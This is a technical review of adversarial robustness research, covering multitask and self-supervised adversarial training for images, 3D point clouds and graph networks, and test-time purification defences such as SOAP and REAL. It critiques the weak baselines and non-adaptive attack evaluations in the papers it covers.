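| −0.5 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The theorem can rank pairs of tasks whose weights and variances are the same, but it can't establish that two tasks are safer than one, since that depends on whether the losses are added or averaged. Like the 2020 theorem, it is also limited when the attack targets the classifier alone, because the damage is then 1 in every row.

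### The curvature term and automatic weights

GAT adds two things to multitask adversarial training. The first is a penalty on what Ghamizi and colleagues call the curvature of the joint loss. For gradients $g_1$ and $g_2$ at an angle $\phi$, it is

$$\xi = (1 - \cos^2\phi)\,\frac{\|g_1 - g_2\|^2}{\|g_1 + g_2\|^2}$$

Among adversarially trained networks, this measure had a correlation of −0.86 with robust accuracy, so they minimize it during training.

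For gradients of equal length, the penalty simplifies to $(1-\cos\phi)^2$, which is 0.25 at a cosine of 0.5 and 2.25 at a cosine of −0.5. Minimizing it therefore pushes the gradients into alignment, but in the theorem alignment is associated with more damage. The cosine itself had a correlation of −0.87 with robust accuracy, which agrees with the theorem. Both correlations can hold if the two gradients usually differ a lot in length, but then the simple case in the theorem doesn't describe these networks. It is also unclear from the definitions whether the gradients are with respect to the pixels, as in the theorem, or the weights.

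The second addition sets the loss weights automatically. Each task has a clean loss and an adversarial loss, and the multiple gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) finds non-negative weights for these losses that sum to 1 and make the combined gradient as short as possible. This time the gradients are with respect to the network's shared parameters.

Suppose the clean loss has the gradient (1, 0) and the adversarial loss (0, 2). The shortest combination uses weights of 0.8 and 0.2, giving (0.8, 0.4). A small step against this vector lowers both losses at the same rate, since its dot product with either gradient is 0.8. Equal weights would give (0.5, 1) and lower the adversarial loss four times as fast as the clean one. When the shortest combination has zero length, the network has reached a Pareto-stationary point, where no small step can improve every loss at once.

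MGDA gives a rotation loss the same priority as the classification loss under attack, even though the classification loss is the main objective. It also tends to assign the larger weight to the loss with the smaller gradient.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Ghamizi and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with ten-step PGD at 8/255, attacking only the classification loss. In their human-labelled task, Macro, the model classifies each image as a vehicle or an animal. Jigsaw, a self-supervised task, uses images cut into 16 pieces. Another self-supervised task is to predict a summary of the image's edge directions, and a third is to predict the image itself.

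| Extra task | Clean (%) | Ten-step PGD (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.49 | 39.09 | 27.01 |
| Jigsaw | 43.99 | 32.95 | 29.63 |
| Rotation | 56.51 | 36.13 | 13.82 |
| Macro | 73.70 | 48.38 | 32.54 |
| Edge directions | 83.39 | 44.59 | not reported |
| Reconstruction | 85.11 | 42.23 | not reported |
| Rotation and Macro | not reported | 56.21 | not reported |

The 56.21% robust accuracy in the abstract comes from combining the rotation and Macro tasks. This figure is hard to interpret without a clean accuracy or an AutoAttack score, especially as rotation alone lowered robustness. Adding jigsaw as a fourth task reduced robust accuracy to 28.24%.

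Macro isn't self-supervised, and it adds no information beyond the class label, which already determines whether an image shows a vehicle or an animal. The added head can therefore only change how training uses the labels. For example, it gives an extra penalty for classifying a dog as a truck but not for classifying it as a cat.

Rotation and jigsaw both severely lowered clean accuracy. One likely reason is that, in the published algorithm, the classifier trains on the rotated or scrambled copy of the image. Clean accuracy fell by more than ten points when Kucer and colleagues replaced upright photographs with rotated ones. The tasks that leave the image unchanged did much better. Predicting edge directions raised clean accuracy by 8.9 points and robust accuracy under PGD by 5.5.

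This can't be the whole explanation. When Ghamizi and colleagues started from pretrained weights, clean accuracy was above 87% with either rotation or jigsaw. Robust accuracy under PGD rose from 27.30% with no extra task to 33.78% with rotation and 35.47% with jigsaw. All three pretrained networks were still less robust than the one trained from scratch without an extra task.

Attacking both losses during training lowered robust accuracy from 36.13% to 24.80% with rotation, and from 48.38% to 36.50% with Macro. This fits the Los Alamos experiments, in which Kucer and colleagues also found that a joint attack hurts robustness when both heads share one image.

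### Weak baselines for the earlier methods

The baseline, ordinary adversarial training, is weak. Its robust accuracy is 39.09% under ten-step PGD, more than 12 points below that of the *Robustness* library's ResNet-50 under a stronger attack, and its clean accuracy is also about 12 points lower. Training on adversarial examples that attacked only the vehicle-or-animal loss, not the ten-class loss, gave 41.98% robust and 83.98% clean accuracy, which ordinary adversarial training should at least match.

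The comparison with earlier self-supervised methods has similar problems. GAT with Macro scores 48.38%, compared with 27.30% for the pretraining of Chen and colleagues and 36.50% for the joint training of Hendrycks and colleagues. But Chen and colleagues reported about 50% or more for their pretrained networks under 20-step PGD. The introduction to *GAT* itself gives 51.56% for a ResNet-50, which is also the AutoAttack score of Chen and colleagues' three-network model.

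The row for Hendrycks and colleagues has the same clean and robust accuracy as the Macro network trained with attacks on both losses, so it may not report results for a rotation network. The rows for TRADES and for a fast form of adversarial training also repeat the scores of networks trained with the Macro task. GAT may still improve on these methods, but the published comparison can't show this.

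### AutoAttack and the source of the gain

Under AutoAttack, Macro's 9.3-point gain on ResNet-50 shrank to 5.5 points. On a Wide ResNet 28-10, its 4.1-point gain under PGD became a 1.9-point loss. Rotation scored 13.2 points lower than no extra task on the ResNet-50 and 10.6 points lower on the Wide ResNet.

Ten-step PGD was clearly a poor test of these networks, because even those that improved lost a lot of accuracy under AutoAttack. Plain adversarially trained networks usually lose three or four points between the two attacks, but here the baseline lost 12, Macro 16 and rotation 22.

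Jigsaw's 2.6-point gain on ResNet-50 is doubtful because the scores are inconsistent. In the same table, the jigsaw network scores 23.00% under Auto-PGD alone but 29.63% under AutoAttack, which includes Auto-PGD. Adding attacks can't raise accuracy on the same network and images. On the Wide ResNet, jigsaw scored 20 points below the baseline.

Ghamizi and colleagues also report that, under standard training, adversarial examples made for a single-task network fooled that network 98.47% of the time but a rotation network only 84.55% of the time. Only the second figure involves transferring the examples to another network, and a second single-task network trained from different random weights might resist them just as well.

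The ablations for Macro suggest that most of the PGD gain came from the weighting:

| Training | Clean (%) | Ten-step PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No extra task | 74.49 | 39.09 |
| Macro, equal weights | 83.00 | 32.16 |
| Macro, MGDA without the curvature term | 83.47 | 44.34 |
| Macro, full GAT | 73.70 | 48.38 |

Adding the task with equal weights made the network less robust than the baseline, though only slightly by another table's figure of 38.24%. Using MGDA instead of equal weights raised robustness by 12.2 points, or by 6.1 points from that other figure, with no loss of clean accuracy. The curvature term raised robustness by another 4.0 points but lowered clean accuracy by 9.8, which looks more like a trade-off than an improvement. MGDA isn't essential, since another automatic method, impartial multitask learning, reached 48.21% robust accuracy.

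The ablations do not include a control that applies MGDA to only the classifier's clean and adversarial losses. If that control also reached 44%, the benefit would come from balancing those two losses, and the extra task would be unnecessary. The ablations also have no AutoAttack scores, so it is unknown which component produced the 5.5 points that remained.

For the self-supervised tasks, other weighting methods did better than MGDA, but the gains were still too small. The best rotation network reached 41.59% accuracy under PGD, which was 2.5 points above the baseline, but its clean accuracy was 18 points lower.

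### Small datasets and chest X-rays

A second task might be most useful when labels are scarce. When training used only 10% of CIFAR-10, GAT raised robust accuracy under ten-step PGD from 12.46% to 39.20% with rotation as the second task and to 32.14% with jigsaw. The macro task added only about one percentage point.

AutoAttack reversed this result. With the same share of the data, the baseline scored 14.27%, rotation 11.56% and jigsaw 11.63%, so rotation's gain of 26.7 points became a loss of 2.7. The PGD scores were already suspicious, because the rotation network's robust accuracy rose to 47.75% with a quarter of the data but fell to 16.63% with half of it.

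The main text reports a different small-data result, a rise from 8.37% to 22.42% with Macro. Those networks were trained on the full dataset before being adversarially fine-tuned on the 10% subset, so labels weren't really scarce.

The chest X-ray experiments used CheXpert, a hospital dataset of 224,316 images, with an ε of 4/255. The score is AUC, the probability that the network ranks a random X-ray with the disease above a random one without it, so random guessing scores 50%. Atelectasis is a partial collapse of the lung, and edema is fluid in the lungs.

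| Disease | Extra task | Clean AUC (%) | AUC under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | None | 58.76 | 50.00 |
| | Patient's gender | 83.35 | 83.00 |
| | Rotation | 74.50 | 78.32 |
| | Jigsaw | 65.92 | 63.81 |
| Edema | None | 52.42 | 55.69 |
| | Patient's gender | 56.07 | 31.46 |
| | Rotation | 55.98 | 52.59 |
| | Jigsaw | 67.77 | 70.47 |
| Pneumonia | None | 56.66 | 38.70 |
| | Patient's gender | 57.59 | 60.08 |
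| | Rotation | 60.00 | 60.76 |
| | Jigsaw | 56.47 | 46.45 |

The rise from 50% to 83% in the abstract comes from predicting gender, a task that relies on patient records and is not self-supervised. The same task lowered the score for edema under attack by 24 points. Rotation and jigsaw improved five of the six results under attack, a better record than on CIFAR-10.

But several networks scored higher under attack than on clean images, including the edema network with no extra task. A working attack should make the ranking worse. The baselines also had clean scores of only 52% to 59%, so they had barely learned to recognize the diseases. In this setting, an extra task may mainly have helped the network learn at all. The X-ray results include no AutoAttack scores to test whether it also made the network more robust.

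## The same idea on 3D point clouds and graphs

Researchers have also combined self-supervised tasks with adversarial training on data other than photographs. In *Adversarially Robust 3D Point Cloud Recognition Using Self-Supervisions*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2021) tried this on networks that recognize objects from 3D point clouds. On their main dataset, the best self-supervised pretraining raised robust accuracy by 2 to 14 points, depending on the network, and the gains held up in repeated runs. Training on the self-supervised task and the recognition task at the same time was much less reliable. A study of graph networks reported gains from such joint training, but it used a weak attack.

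### Point clouds, networks and tasks

A point cloud is a list of points on an object's surface, each with x, y and z coordinates. A laser scanner can produce one, or a program can sample the points from a computer-designed model. The order of the points has no meaning.

Sun and colleagues used 1,024 points per object and scaled each object to fit a cube from −1 to 1 on each axis. That gives 3,072 coordinates, the same as the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image. Their main attack shifts every coordinate by up to 0.05, which is 2.5% of its range. The usual limit for images is about 3%. They trained with seven steps of PGD and tested with 200.

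They compared three networks. PointNet processes each point separately and then pools the results. DGCNN also compares each point with its 20 nearest neighbours, so it learns the local shape of the surface. PCT is a transformer, in which every point can influence every other. They used the datasets ModelNet40 and ModelNet10, which contain computer-designed objects in 40 and 10 classes, and ScanObjectNN, which contains real indoor scans in 15 classes.

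The self-supervised tasks were:

- **Rotation:** The program turns the object to one of 6 or 18 directions, and the network predicts which.
- **Jigsaw:** The program cuts the cube into 27 or 64 cells and shuffles them. The network predicts, for every point, which cell it came from.
- **Autoencoding:** The network compresses the object into one vector, and a decoder rebuilds the points from it.

The autoencoding loss is the Chamfer distance. For an original cloud $X$ of $n$ points and a rebuilt cloud $\hat{X}$, it is

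$$d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{y \in X}\,\min_{z \in \hat{X}} \|y - z\|^2$$

If every original point is 0.1 away from its nearest rebuilt point, the loss is 0.01. The decoder can list its points in any order.

### Pretraining helped more reliably than joint training

The pretraining experiments covered 14 settings, which combined variants of the three tasks with ordinary or adversarial pretraining, always followed by full adversarial fine-tuning. The joint training experiments covered seven. The table gives the range of robust accuracy in percent.

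| Dataset | Network | No extra task | Pretraining | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelNet40 | PointNet | 37.9 | 42.1–52.1 | 42.1–46.7 |
| | DGCNN | 62.0 | 61.8–67.4 | 60.7–62.3 |
| | PCT | 49.1 | 49.5–51.3 | 40.9–49.2 |
| ScanObjectNN | PointNet | 23.7 | 23.8–25.5 | 23.9–25.5 |
| | DGCNN | 30.9 | 32.2–41.3 | 34.7–38.9 |
| | PCT | 20.5 | 20.1–28.7 | 19.8–20.8 |
| ModelNet10 | PointNet | 79.7 | 79.0–80.8 | 77.9–79.9 |
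| | DGCNN | 86.3 | 84.9–90.5 | 85.7–88.6 |
| | PCT | 80.0 | 80.1–83.9 | 73.8–80.3 |

Pretraining beat the baseline in 117 of 126 comparisons, and joint training did so in 35 of 63. Joint training was unreliable, but it helped PointNet in every setting on two datasets and raised DGCNN's robust accuracy on ScanObjectNN by up to 8.0 points. Most of the cases where it fell well below the baseline were on PCT.

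These results come from one random seed, but Sun and colleagues reran the baseline and the best pretraining setting for each network and dataset with five seeds. The average gains on ModelNet40 were 13.9 points for PointNet, 5.2 for DGCNN and 2.1 for PCT. Across all nine combinations of network and dataset, the smallest gain was 1.1 points, and every gain was at least about three times its standard error. This is much better evidence than most of the image studies provide.

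The baseline also looks fairer than many used for images. Before adding any task, Sun and colleagues changed the learning-rate schedule and removed parts of PointNet and PCT that made adversarial training unstable. These changes raised robust accuracy on ModelNet40 by 3.3 to 4.9 points, more than pretraining later added to PCT.

However, the pretrained networks trained for 500 epochs in total, half of them fine-tuning, while the baseline trained for only 250. No baseline trained for 500 epochs, and none started from an ordinary classifier. As with pretraining on images, some of the benefit may come from a warm start rather than from self-supervision.

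Adversarial pretraining was not consistently better than ordinary pretraining. Averaged over all tasks and networks, it was 0.7 points worse on ModelNet40, 1.9 points better on ScanObjectNN and 1.2 points better on ModelNet10.

Jigsaw was usually the best task. On ModelNet40, it brought DGCNN to between 65.3% and 67.4%, while no other task exceeded 64.1%. Sun and colleagues argue that jigsaw teaches robust local features, which stop small shifts in the points from affecting the final answer. DGCNN's focus on neighbouring points would explain its higher baseline in the same way. But their version of PCT also starts with two DGCNN-style layers, and it was much less robust. They attribute this to attention, which lets a perturbed point affect all the others. The evidence for either explanation is weak because it comes from only three networks, which differ in many ways.

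### Does a distribution gap explain the failures?

Sun and colleagues attribute the weak results of joint training to a gap between the data for the two tasks. Rotating a photograph of a dog moves a patch of brown fur but leaves it brown. Rotating a point cloud by 90 degrees about the vertical axis moves a point at (0.9, 0.1, 0.3) to (−0.1, 0.9, 0.3), and these coordinates are the network's only input. In joint training, the shared layers have to handle rotated and unrotated objects at once, whereas with pretraining they can adapt to the unrotated objects afterwards.

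The classifier always received ordinary objects, so this problem differs from the one Kucer and colleagues found when they replaced upright photographs with rotated ones. Sun and colleagues also normalized the two kinds of input separately inside the network, but this did not prevent the losses.

If the gap causes the harm, autoencoding should avoid it because its input is the unmodified object. On PCT, joint training with rotation or jigsaw lowered robust accuracy on ModelNet40 by 4.8 to 8.2 points, but joint training with autoencoding left it within 0.4 points of the baseline.

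The explanation fits the other networks less well. PointNet takes the same coordinates as input, yet in joint training on ModelNet40, rotation and jigsaw averaged 45.2%, compared with 43.5% for autoencoding. For DGCNN on ScanObjectNN, rotation and jigsaw averaged 38.1%, compared with 35.4% for autoencoding. The tasks with the larger gap did better in both cases, so the gap seems to do harm mainly when combined with attention, as Sun and colleagues partly recognize.

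Removing the gap also didn't make joint training useful for PCT. Joint training with autoencoding never raised its robust accuracy by more than 0.3 points, while autoencoder pretraining added 0.9 to 1.6 points on ModelNet40 and 1.1 to 4.3 on ScanObjectNN. The gap can explain why some tasks did harm, but not why autoencoding, which was harmless, helped only as pretraining.

One possible cause of the harm to PCT is the weight on the second task, which was 1 in every joint run. A jigsaw head that guesses at random among 27 cells adds 3.30 to the loss, almost as much as the 3.69 from a classifier that guesses at random among 40 classes. The rotation loss carried much less weight in the 2019 image experiments, and a smaller weight might have avoided the harm here. It would also be useful to limit the rotations to a few degrees and check whether the harm shrinks with the gap.

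*PointCAT* (Huang, Dong and colleagues, 2022) is a later method that does not use rotated or shuffled inputs. It trains a second network to add damaging noise to each object, then uses a contrastive loss with class labels, as Bui and colleagues did for images, to pull together the features of clean and noisy objects of the same class. On PointNet, an untargeted PGD attack succeeded 68.0% of the time after PointCAT training and 82.6% after plain adversarial training. Under three of AutoAttack's four attacks, the rates were much closer, at 63.9% and 65.2%. The PGD and AutoAttack settings apparently differed, since AutoAttack should otherwise succeed more often than PGD, but the AutoAttack result gives little reason to prefer PointCAT.

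### Other attacks and averaged networks

Sun and colleagues also tested their best pretrained networks against attacks they had not used in training. These included PGD on the margin between the correct class and the highest-scoring wrong class, PGD with momentum, and an attack they call Auto Attack, which their supplement says was only the adaptive PGD part of AutoAttack. Averaged over five runs, pretraining improved results by 2.6 to 15.3 points on ModelNet40 and 1.0 to 10.1 on ScanObjectNN. The benefit is therefore not specific to one gradient attack, although the tests included no gradient-free search.

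An attacker can also remove points or add them. When training and testing both used attacks that removed or added 100 points, the best jigsaw pretraining raised DGCNN's robust accuracy on ScanObjectNN from 77.1% to 80.7% against removal and from 63.5% to 68.2% against addition.

Combining networks pretrained on the three tasks gave the highest scores. On ModelNet40, the best combinations reached 53.5% with PointNet, 69.4% with DGCNN and 57.9% with PCT. They beat the best single pretrained network of each type by 1.4, 2.0 and 6.6 points.

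Sun and colleagues conclude that different tasks produce different weaknesses, because attacks made for a network pretrained on one task were less effective on a network pretrained on another. On ModelNet40, robust accuracy was at least about 10 points higher under these transferred attacks. But the difference was also about 10 points when they transferred attacks between networks with the same pretraining task and different random seeds. This suggests much of the diversity comes from the seeds. Different tasks may add some diversity on ScanObjectNN, where the difference between tasks was about 15 points. The paper doesn't report results for combining networks that share a task, so the benefit of using several tasks remains unknown.

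### Self-supervised tasks on graphs

A graph is a set of nodes joined by links. In Cora, a standard benchmark, the nodes are scientific papers, the links are citations, and the task is to predict each paper's subject. Only 140 of the nearly 3,000 papers have labels for training. A graph convolutional network classifies a paper by combining its features with those of the papers linked to it.

*When Does Self-Supervision Help Graph Convolutional Networks?* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2020) designs or adapts three tasks for these networks. In node clustering, an algorithm groups nodes with similar features, and the network predicts each node's group. Graph partitioning works the same way, except that the groups are parts of the graph of similar size with as few links as possible between them. In graph completion, the network reconstructs a node's masked features from its neighbours.

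For the robustness tests, they added each task as an auxiliary loss to adversarial training. They attacked the models with Nettack, an algorithm that changes the links or features of one chosen node, and limited it to two changes. The table gives the average percent accuracy over five runs.

| Dataset | Training | No attack | Links | Features | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | Ordinary | 80.61 | 28.72 | 44.06 | 8.18 |
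| | Adversarial | 80.24 | 54.58 | 75.25 | 39.08 |
| | With clustering | 80.26 | 55.54 | 76.24 | 41.84 |
| | With partitioning | 80.42 | 56.36 | 75.88 | 41.57 |
| | With completion | 79.64 | 59.05 | 76.04 | 47.14 |
| Citeseer | Ordinary | 71.05 | 13.68 | 22.08 | 3.08 |
| | Adversarial | 69.98 | 39.32 | 63.12 | 26.20 |
| | With clustering | 70.13 | 40.32 | 63.67 | 27.02 |
| | With partitioning | 69.96 | 41.05 | 64.06 | 28.70 |
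| | With completion | 69.98 | 40.42 | 63.50 | 27.16 |

Every task improved on adversarial training under every attack. Completion on Cora had the largest gain, 8.06 points against the combined attack, which is about four times its standard error. On Citeseer, the same task gained 0.96 points, less than one standard error.

You et al. also conclude that clustering protects best against changed features and partitioning against changed links, since clustering uses features and partitioning uses links. The results don't clearly support this. Completion was the best defence against changed links on Cora, and partitioning beat clustering against changed features on Citeseer.

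### The graph attacks were not adaptive

You and colleagues did not adapt Nettack, a general-purpose attack, to their defence. An adaptive attack could, for example, include the completion loss in its objective. In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023) designed adaptive attacks for seven popular graph defences and found that most of the defences were no better or only slightly better than an undefended network. They excluded adversarial training, so their result gives reason to doubt You and colleagues' gains but does not refute them.

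A second problem is that You and colleagues' training graph already contains the test papers, without their labels. Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, proved that in this setting a network can be perfectly robust by memorizing the clean graph and ignoring the attacker's changes. *EvA* (2025), which introduces a newer graph attack, raises the same objection. Gosch and colleagues also found that most of the robustness in an earlier study came from training on guessed labels for the unlabelled nodes. You and colleagues' adversarial training uses guessed labels too. Their baseline has the same advantage, so that advantage alone can't explain the 8.06 points, but completion could help the network memorize the test papers' surroundings. Testing on papers added after training would show whether it does.

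*On the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Contrastive Learning Methods* (Guerranti, Yi et al., 2023) used adaptive attacks to test self-supervised graph networks without adversarial training, and found no consistent benefit from self-supervision. On NCI1, a dataset for classifying whole graphs, three contrastive methods lost 56% to 80% of their clean accuracy, while two supervised networks lost 49% and 55%. The main exception was Deep Graph Infomax, which learns to distinguish the real graph from a corrupted one. On Cora, it had 75.7% accuracy under attack, compared with 59.4% for a supervised network.

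### Which tasks suit the main task

A self-supervised task is most likely to help if its labels are related to the classes. Papers that cite each other often share a subject. You and colleagues added partitioning, which groups papers by citation links, to five kinds of graph network on three datasets, and clean accuracy rose in 14 of 15 cases. Clustering, which groups papers by their features, lowered clean accuracy for all five networks on PubMed, a larger dataset with fewer features per paper. You and colleagues suggest that similar features are a poor guide to a paper's subject there.

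The best way to combine the tasks also depends on the network. On PubMed, partitioning raised the clean accuracy of a graph convolutional network from 79.10% to 80.00% as an auxiliary loss, but only to 79.19% as pretraining. You et al. suspect that fine-tuning easily overwrites what such a shallow network learned in pretraining. They did not compare the two schemes under attack, so their result doesn't contradict the opposite result for robustness on point clouds.

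Clean accuracy is a poor predictor of which task will improve robustness. Without adversarial training, completion barely changed clean accuracy on Cora (81.03%, compared with 81.00%), yet it produced the largest gain under attack. Completion trains the network to infer a paper's features from its neighbours, which could help when an attacker has changed those features, even if it adds little when they are intact.

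## Using the auxiliary task to repair inputs at test time

In the studies so far, the self-supervised task only regularizes training, and the finished classifier doesn't use it. But the task needs no class labels, so a defender can also run it on every new image. An attack on the classifier often raises the self-supervised loss, even if the attacker ignores that loss. The defender can then adjust the image to lower the loss before classifying it.

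*Online Adversarial Purification Based on Self-Supervised Learning* (Shi, Holtz and Mishne, 2021) used the auxiliary task to repair inputs at test time and reported more than 50% accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training. When another group attacked the classifier and the repair step together, accuracy fell to 3.7%.

### Choosing a task that can guide repairs

Shi and colleagues call their method SOAP, for self-supervised online adversarial purification. Training minimizes the usual weighted sum of a classification loss and a self-supervised loss. The training images contain random noise but no adversarial perturbations, so each epoch takes much less time than an epoch of adversarial training with PGD.

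A task suitable for repair has to react to adversarial perturbations, run quickly, and have a gradient for every pixel. It also has to suit the data. Shi and colleagues tried three tasks:

- **Reconstruction:** A decoder rebuilds the image from the network's features, and the loss is the squared difference from the original. They used this on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, because photographs are hard to rebuild this way.
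- **Rotation prediction:** A second head predicts the angle of four rotated copies, as in the 2019 method. It doesn't suit digits, since some of them look the same upside down.
- **Label consistency:** The loss is the squared distance between the logits for two altered copies of the image. This needs no extra head.

At test time, the label consistency task uses the input itself and a flipped and cropped copy. Including the uncropped input allows the repair to change every pixel.

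### Running PGD in reverse

The repair works like PGD with the sign changed. It starts with a correction δ of zero and repeats

$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_{[-\epsilon_r,\,\epsilon_r]}\left(\delta - \gamma\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L_{\text{self}}(x+\delta)\right)\right)$$

where $x$ is the image as received and $\epsilon_r$ limits the size of the correction. On CIFAR-10, SOAP takes five steps with a step size γ of 4/255.

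Suppose an attack has raised a pixel value from 100 to 108, and the gradient of the self-supervised loss stays positive at that pixel during the repair. With a limit of $\epsilon_r$ = 8/255, the repair lowers the value to 104 and then to 100. With a limit of 4/255, it stops at 104, which leaves half of the attack in place. With 16/255, it continues to 92, which is 8 below the original value. If the gradient has the wrong sign, the repair moves the pixel further from its original value.

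The defender doesn't know the attacker's ε, so SOAP tries several limits on the size of the repair for each image and keeps the smallest one that gives the lowest self-supervised loss. Plots show the average loss levelling off at a limit slightly above the attacker's true ε. A small overestimate does little harm because the network has learned to tolerate noise. For rotation, the usual cross-entropy loss led to limits that were too small, so Shi and colleagues replaced it with a squared error during repair.

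The table gives their CIFAR-10 results under 20-step PGD at 8/255. The attack targets the classifier alone and ignores the repair.

| Network | Method | Clean (%) | PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Adversarial training | 74.23 | 42.11 |
| | Rotation, no repair | 73.64 | 0.47 |
| | Rotation, with repair | 71.97 | 38.53 |
| | Label consistency, no repair | 86.36 | 0.15 |
| | Label consistency, with repair | 84.07 | 51.42 |
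| Wide ResNet 28-10 | Adversarial training | 85.92 | 41.50 |
| | Rotation, no repair | 88.68 | 8.52 |
| | Rotation, with repair | 90.94 | 51.90 |
| | Label consistency, no repair | 93.40 | 3.55 |
| | Label consistency, with repair | 91.89 | 53.58 |

In the rows without repair, the self-supervised task acts only as a regularizer, without adversarial training, and the network has almost no robustness. Nearly all of the reported robustness therefore comes from the repair.

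The adversarially trained baselines are also weak. With Wang and colleagues' plain adversarial training, a Wide ResNet 28-10 reached 54.37% accuracy under 100-step PGD, slightly more than SOAP's best result. If SOAP's repair held up under stronger attacks, its remaining advantages would be higher clean accuracy and training that takes less compute.

### When the attacker knows about the repair

Shi and colleagues did test an attacker who knows about the self-supervised task. This attacker raises the classification loss while keeping the self-supervised loss low, so that the repair has little to correct:

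$$\max_{x'}\; L_{\text{class}}(x', y) - \beta\, L_{\text{self}}(x')$$

As β increased, accuracy after repair rose for reconstruction and label consistency but stayed about the same for rotation. They concluded that knowing about the defence doesn't straightforwardly help an attacker.

Mao, Chiquier and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks are Reversible with Natural Supervision*, reached the same conclusion with a different kind of repair. They took classifiers that other groups had trained adversarially and used clean images to train a small contrastive head on top of each one. At test time, they take 40 gradient steps to lower the contrastive loss, changing the input by at most twice the attacker's ε. The self-supervised task doesn't affect the classifier's weights, so it isn't a regularizer.

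In Mao and colleagues' test, an attacker who tried harder to keep the contrastive loss low reduced the benefit of the repair, but also did less damage to the classifier. They called this a "lose-lose situation" for the attacker, who seemed to do best by ignoring the defence. The argument comes from the 2020 multitask theory, in which fooling several tasks at once is harder than fooling one. It is more likely to apply here than to a regularizer, because the defence uses the second head at test time.

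However, neither test is strong enough to support the conclusion. Both formulas measure the losses on the image before the repair, but an attacker only needs the classifier to be wrong afterward. The self-supervised loss can start high, as long as lowering it doesn't restore the right class.

Repairing an input by minimizing a label consistency loss can still leave it misclassified. Suppose the network gives an attacked photograph of a dog logits of 5 for cat and 1 for dog, and gives its flipped copy 2 for cat and 3 for dog. The squared distance between them is 3² + 2² = 13. The repair can reduce this to zero by making the two copies' logits match, whether the matching logits favor dog or cat. The loss is the same either way, so it doesn't indicate which class is correct.

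With rotation on ResNet-18, SOAP's accuracy was 35.80% under the single-step attack and 38.53% under 20 steps of PGD. More steps should make an attack stronger and lower accuracy, so PGD was probably a poor test of the full system.

### The independent test in 2022

Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, retested nine defences that run an optimization on each input. A classifier trained with a regularizer is still an ordinary network, so AutoAttack can test it directly. AutoAttack isn't designed for defences with a repair step, so RobustBench excludes them.

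Two of the nine defences, SOAP with label consistency and the contrastive repair, use standard self-supervised tasks. A third, AID-purifier, is closely related. It trains a detector to distinguish clean images from attacked ones, then adjusts each input until the detector classifies it as clean. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and the computation needed to classify an image, relative to the same classifier without the defence.

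| Defence | Reported (%) | Retested (%) | Classifier alone (%) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOAP, label consistency | 51.02 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 518× |
| Contrastive repair | 63.83 | 58.4 | 59.4 | 407× |
| AID-purifier | 52.65 | 43.8 | 49.3 | 40× |

SOAP lost almost all its robustness, even though the retest used the published code and trained network. The adversarially trained classifier scored 58.4% with the contrastive repair and 59.4% without it. This difference is too small to support Croce and colleagues' conclusion that the repair does harm, but the repair clearly didn't help. They had to use batches of 50 images instead of 512 to fit the test on one processor, which may have weakened the defence somewhat. AID-purifier lowered its classifier's score by about five points.

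Five of the nine defences in the study used a classifier that was already robust, and none of the five improved on it.

Much of the contrastive repair's largest reported gain for the retested CIFAR-10 classifier, from 60.22% to 67.79% accuracy, came from misusing AutoAttack. Mao and colleagues ran AutoAttack on the classifier alone and passed the resulting images to the repair step. By default, AutoAttack returns the original image when it fails to fool the classifier. It failed on about 60% of the images, so most of the "attacked" images were clean. This explains why AutoAttack seemed weaker than PGD, which lowered accuracy after repair to 64.64%. When Croce and colleagues passed on the strongest failed attempts instead of the clean images, accuracy was 63.9%. This is still 4.5 points above the classifier alone, so the repair does help against an attacker who doesn't know about it.

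Even this benefit may depend on where the comparison images for the contrastive loss come from. The published code takes them from the same batch of attacked images. When Croce and colleagues used separate images that the attacker couldn't see, the repair gave no improvement over the classifier alone, even against attacks that targeted only the classifier.

A test has to treat the repair and the classifier as one system, and compare the result with that for the classifier alone. Adding the self-supervised loss to a standard attack isn't enough. If such an attack does worse than one that ignores the defence, that shows only that its search failed, since an attacker who knows about the defence can always choose to ignore it.

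The added computation is also hard to justify. SOAP tries 11 correction limits with five steps each and two copies of the image, which makes 110 forward and backward passes before the final prediction. Shi and colleagues describe the added time per image as practically negligible, but a repair step adds it to every prediction, whereas adversarial training requires its extra computation only once. Croce and colleagues suggest that the extra computation at test time could become an advantage if a defence imposed even more on the attacker.

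### Repair with a low-entropy prior

Ma, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Adversarial Sample with Low Entropy Prior for Test-Time Defense*, add a second signal to the repair, the entropy of the network's prediction. Entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is, and it is zero when one class gets all the probability and highest when every class gets the same. When the prediction for a clean image has low entropy, it is usually correct. Many attacked images also get low-entropy predictions, but these are wrong, and stronger attacks tend to make the network more confident in them.

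Their method, REAL, works in two stages. The first lowers the self-supervised loss while raising the entropy, which moves the image back toward the decision boundary. The second lowers both, so that the network settles on a confident answer again. With $V$ as the entropy on a scale from 0 to 1, the weights on the entropy term are

$$\beta_{\text{first}} = \alpha(1-V)^2, \qquad \beta_{\text{second}} = \alpha V^2$$

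with α = 0.25. A confident prediction with $V$ = 0.1 gets a weight of 0.20 in the first stage, and an uncertain one with $V$ = 0.8 gets only 0.01. The two stages repeat for up to five rounds. In most of the experiments, REAL leaves an image alone if its entropy and self-supervised loss are both already low.

REAL can use reconstruction, label consistency or a contrastive task. These CIFAR-10 results are for SOAP's ResNet-18 with label consistency. C&W and DeepFool are attacks that search for perturbations with a small overall length.

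| Test | SOAP (%) | SOAP with REAL (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 84.07 | 78.82 |
| Single-step attack | 51.02 | 58.29 |
| 20-step PGD | 51.42 | 62.43 |
| C&W | 73.95 | 85.80 |
| DeepFool | 74.79 | 82.01 |
| AutoAttack | 70.37 | 70.48 |
| Attack on classifier and repair | 3.60 | 18.70 |

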